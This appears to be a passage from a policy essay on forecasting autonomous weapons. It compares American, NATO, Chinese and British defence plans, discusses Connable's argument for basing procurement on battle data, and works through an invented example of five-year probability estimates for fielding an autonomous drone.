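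A planner who can meet that 30-day deadline for adopting a new model does not have to predict in 2026 what models will do in 2030. The deadline works for software that runs in a data centre, such as a program that helps staff plan an operation. It helps much less with a drone, because the manufacturer has already chosen the computer, sensors and airframe, and testers cannot run thousands of trials on new targeting software in 30 days.

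Pentagon spending on autonomy has grown quickly, but the dates for autonomous combat remain unclear. O'Hanlon reports that the Pentagon spent $7.4 billion on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work in 2017, up from $5.6 billion in 2012. For 2027 it has requested $54 billion for a single autonomous warfare group, about seven times the 2017 figure. The categories differ, since the new sum would buy weapons as well as research, but an increase of this size suggests that officials expect useful machines within a few years. The request is still weak evidence of when those machines will arrive, because Congress has to approve the money and Replicator fell far short of its target.

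Britain separates its long-range thinking from its targets. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055*, published in 2024, describes several possible futures without trying to predict which will occur. This keeps planners from basing everything on one date, but because the report assigns no probabilities, planners cannot tell how much to spend on preparing for each future.

Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 proposes that crewed vehicles make up 20 per cent of the army's striking power, reusable uncrewed machines 40 per cent, and "consumables" the other 40. Consumables include shells and rockets as well as one-way drones, so the uncrewed 80 per cent includes weapons that armies have used for centuries. As with the American goals for 2010 and 2015, an army could meet these targets with remote control alone. The review also calls for a network linking sensors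 to weapons by 2027, but sets no year for letting that network attack without a person's approval.

### How far these forecasts can be tested

The table puts the same four questions to each forecast or plan.

| Forecast or plan | Explicit computing curve? | Probabilities? | What would prove it wrong? | Much faster AI progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon, to 2040 | No, only past transistor counts | In words, such as "likely" | Nothing named | Expects possible acceleration, without a separate forecast |
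| NATO, to 2045 | No | None for autonomous combat | Nothing named | One sentence |
| China's official goals | No | No | No public measure | Not discussed |
| US AI strategy, 2026 | No | No | Missed deadlines | Adopts new models quickly |
| British defence review, 2025 | No | No | Missed deadlines | No separate timetable |

Defence planners no longer extrapolate from the growth of computing power, which has removed one source of false precision. But anyone could check the Pentagon's forecast of a terahertz processor by 2013, and later planners learned something about heat and clock speeds from its failure. NATO's forecasters never said how common autonomous weapons would be, so they will not have been wrong if the weapons are still rare in 2045.

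O'Hanlon wrote that the odds of major breakthroughs in AI and related fields were "high", which is a poor substitute for a numerical probability. One reader may take it to mean 60 per cent and another 95, and they would make different purchases. The forecast is also harder to judge without a number, because if the breakthroughs had not come, that would have counted much more against a forecast of 95 per cent than against one of 60.

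The last column may matter most for decisions being made now. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic continued, twenty years of progress at the old rate would take ten, and the progress forecast for 2046 would arrive in 2036. None of these plans includes an alternative timetable for that case, though the American approach allows officials to react.

### Connable's case for battle data

In *Betting on blue*, Connable (2026) argues that NATO should base the forecasts it uses to buy weapons on evidence from real wars, and that its present evidence on land warfare is inadequate. Connable, who directs the non-profit Battle Research Group, uses the new Ground Combat Database to show what planners could learn by comparing many cases over time. He warns that unless they study land warfare around the world, NATO may buy the wrong equipment even for the threat from Russia.

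Such records could help planners estimate how much an army would gain from autonomy, which computing curves don't measure. In an invented example, jamming stops 40 of every 100 drone attacks, and the other 60 hit their targets. If software that takes over when the link fails lets half of those 40 succeed, hits rise from 60 to 80, or by a third. The software is then worth buying if it adds less than a third to the cost of an attack. With such figures for several wars, a planner could estimate when armies would want the software, which O'Hanlon found hardest to predict.

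The wider range of cases also matters because data from a single war can mislead planners. The figure for jamming in Afghanistan would have been close to zero, so a planner with data from that war alone would have seen no reason to pay for autonomy. A planner with data only from Ukraine might overestimate the need for it in a war against a poorly equipped enemy.

But past battles cannot show when software will be able to distinguish a tank from a decoy, because few of them involved software used for that task. Planners still need tests of successive systems to estimate that date. Planners relying on battle data would also have been slow to recognise the importance of small attack drones, which armies did not use on a large scale until the war in Ukraine.

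### Short forecasts and a single date

At NATO's 2025 foresight conference, Lieutenant General Max Nielsen, head of the NATO Defense College, said that predictions of warfare should consider human adaptability and the timeline of new technology, among other factors (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). Planners could account for both by replacing a single date with probabilities for shorter periods and revising them as evidence comes in.

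Suppose a planner in 2026 defines a test: a drone must find and attack vehicles in woodland, under jamming, with fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 attacks. The planner then estimates when an army will first field such a drone. The numbers here are invented:

| Period | Estimate in 2026 | Estimate in 2031, if no drone has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2031 | 30% | – |
| 2031–2036 | 30% | 43% |
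| 2036–2041 | 15% | 21% |
| 2041–2046 | 10% | 14% |
| Later or never | 15% | 21% |

The second column of estimates comes from dividing each remaining chance by 0.7, the probability that nothing would happen in the first five years. This assumes that the planner has learned nothing else. The next figure should be higher than 43 per cent if drones had come close to passing by 2031, and lower if testers had found that decoys fooled every drone.

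A single forecast from the same estimates would be about 2034, the year by which the chance of success reaches half. A planner given only that date would not see the 30 per cent chance that an enemy has the drone by 2031, which is high enough to justify buying defences early, or the 25 per cent chance that the drone arrives after 2041 or never, which is a good reason not to scrap every crewed vehicle. Nobody could score the single date before the 2030s, whereas planners can score the first of the five-year estimates in 2031, along with similar estimates for other weapons.

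Short-range forecasts are often wrong too. Replicator missed a target two years away, and AI models made Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 look too low within about two months of her making it. But Cotra could correct her estimate in March, while the Pentagon's planners repeated their 18-month doubling time in 2007, about three years after clock speeds had stalled.

Revising a forecast is useful only if the planner can still change the purchase. A drone maker that redesigns its product every few weeks can follow a forecast that changes every year. A major American weapon takes 12 years on average from programme start to first operational use, so an air force that waited until 2031 for better evidence would receive its aircraft in about 2043. Planners still have to guess what the 2040s will require of the airframe, engine and generator. They can choose the computer and software later, provided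 the designers leave enough space, electricity and cooling for replacements.
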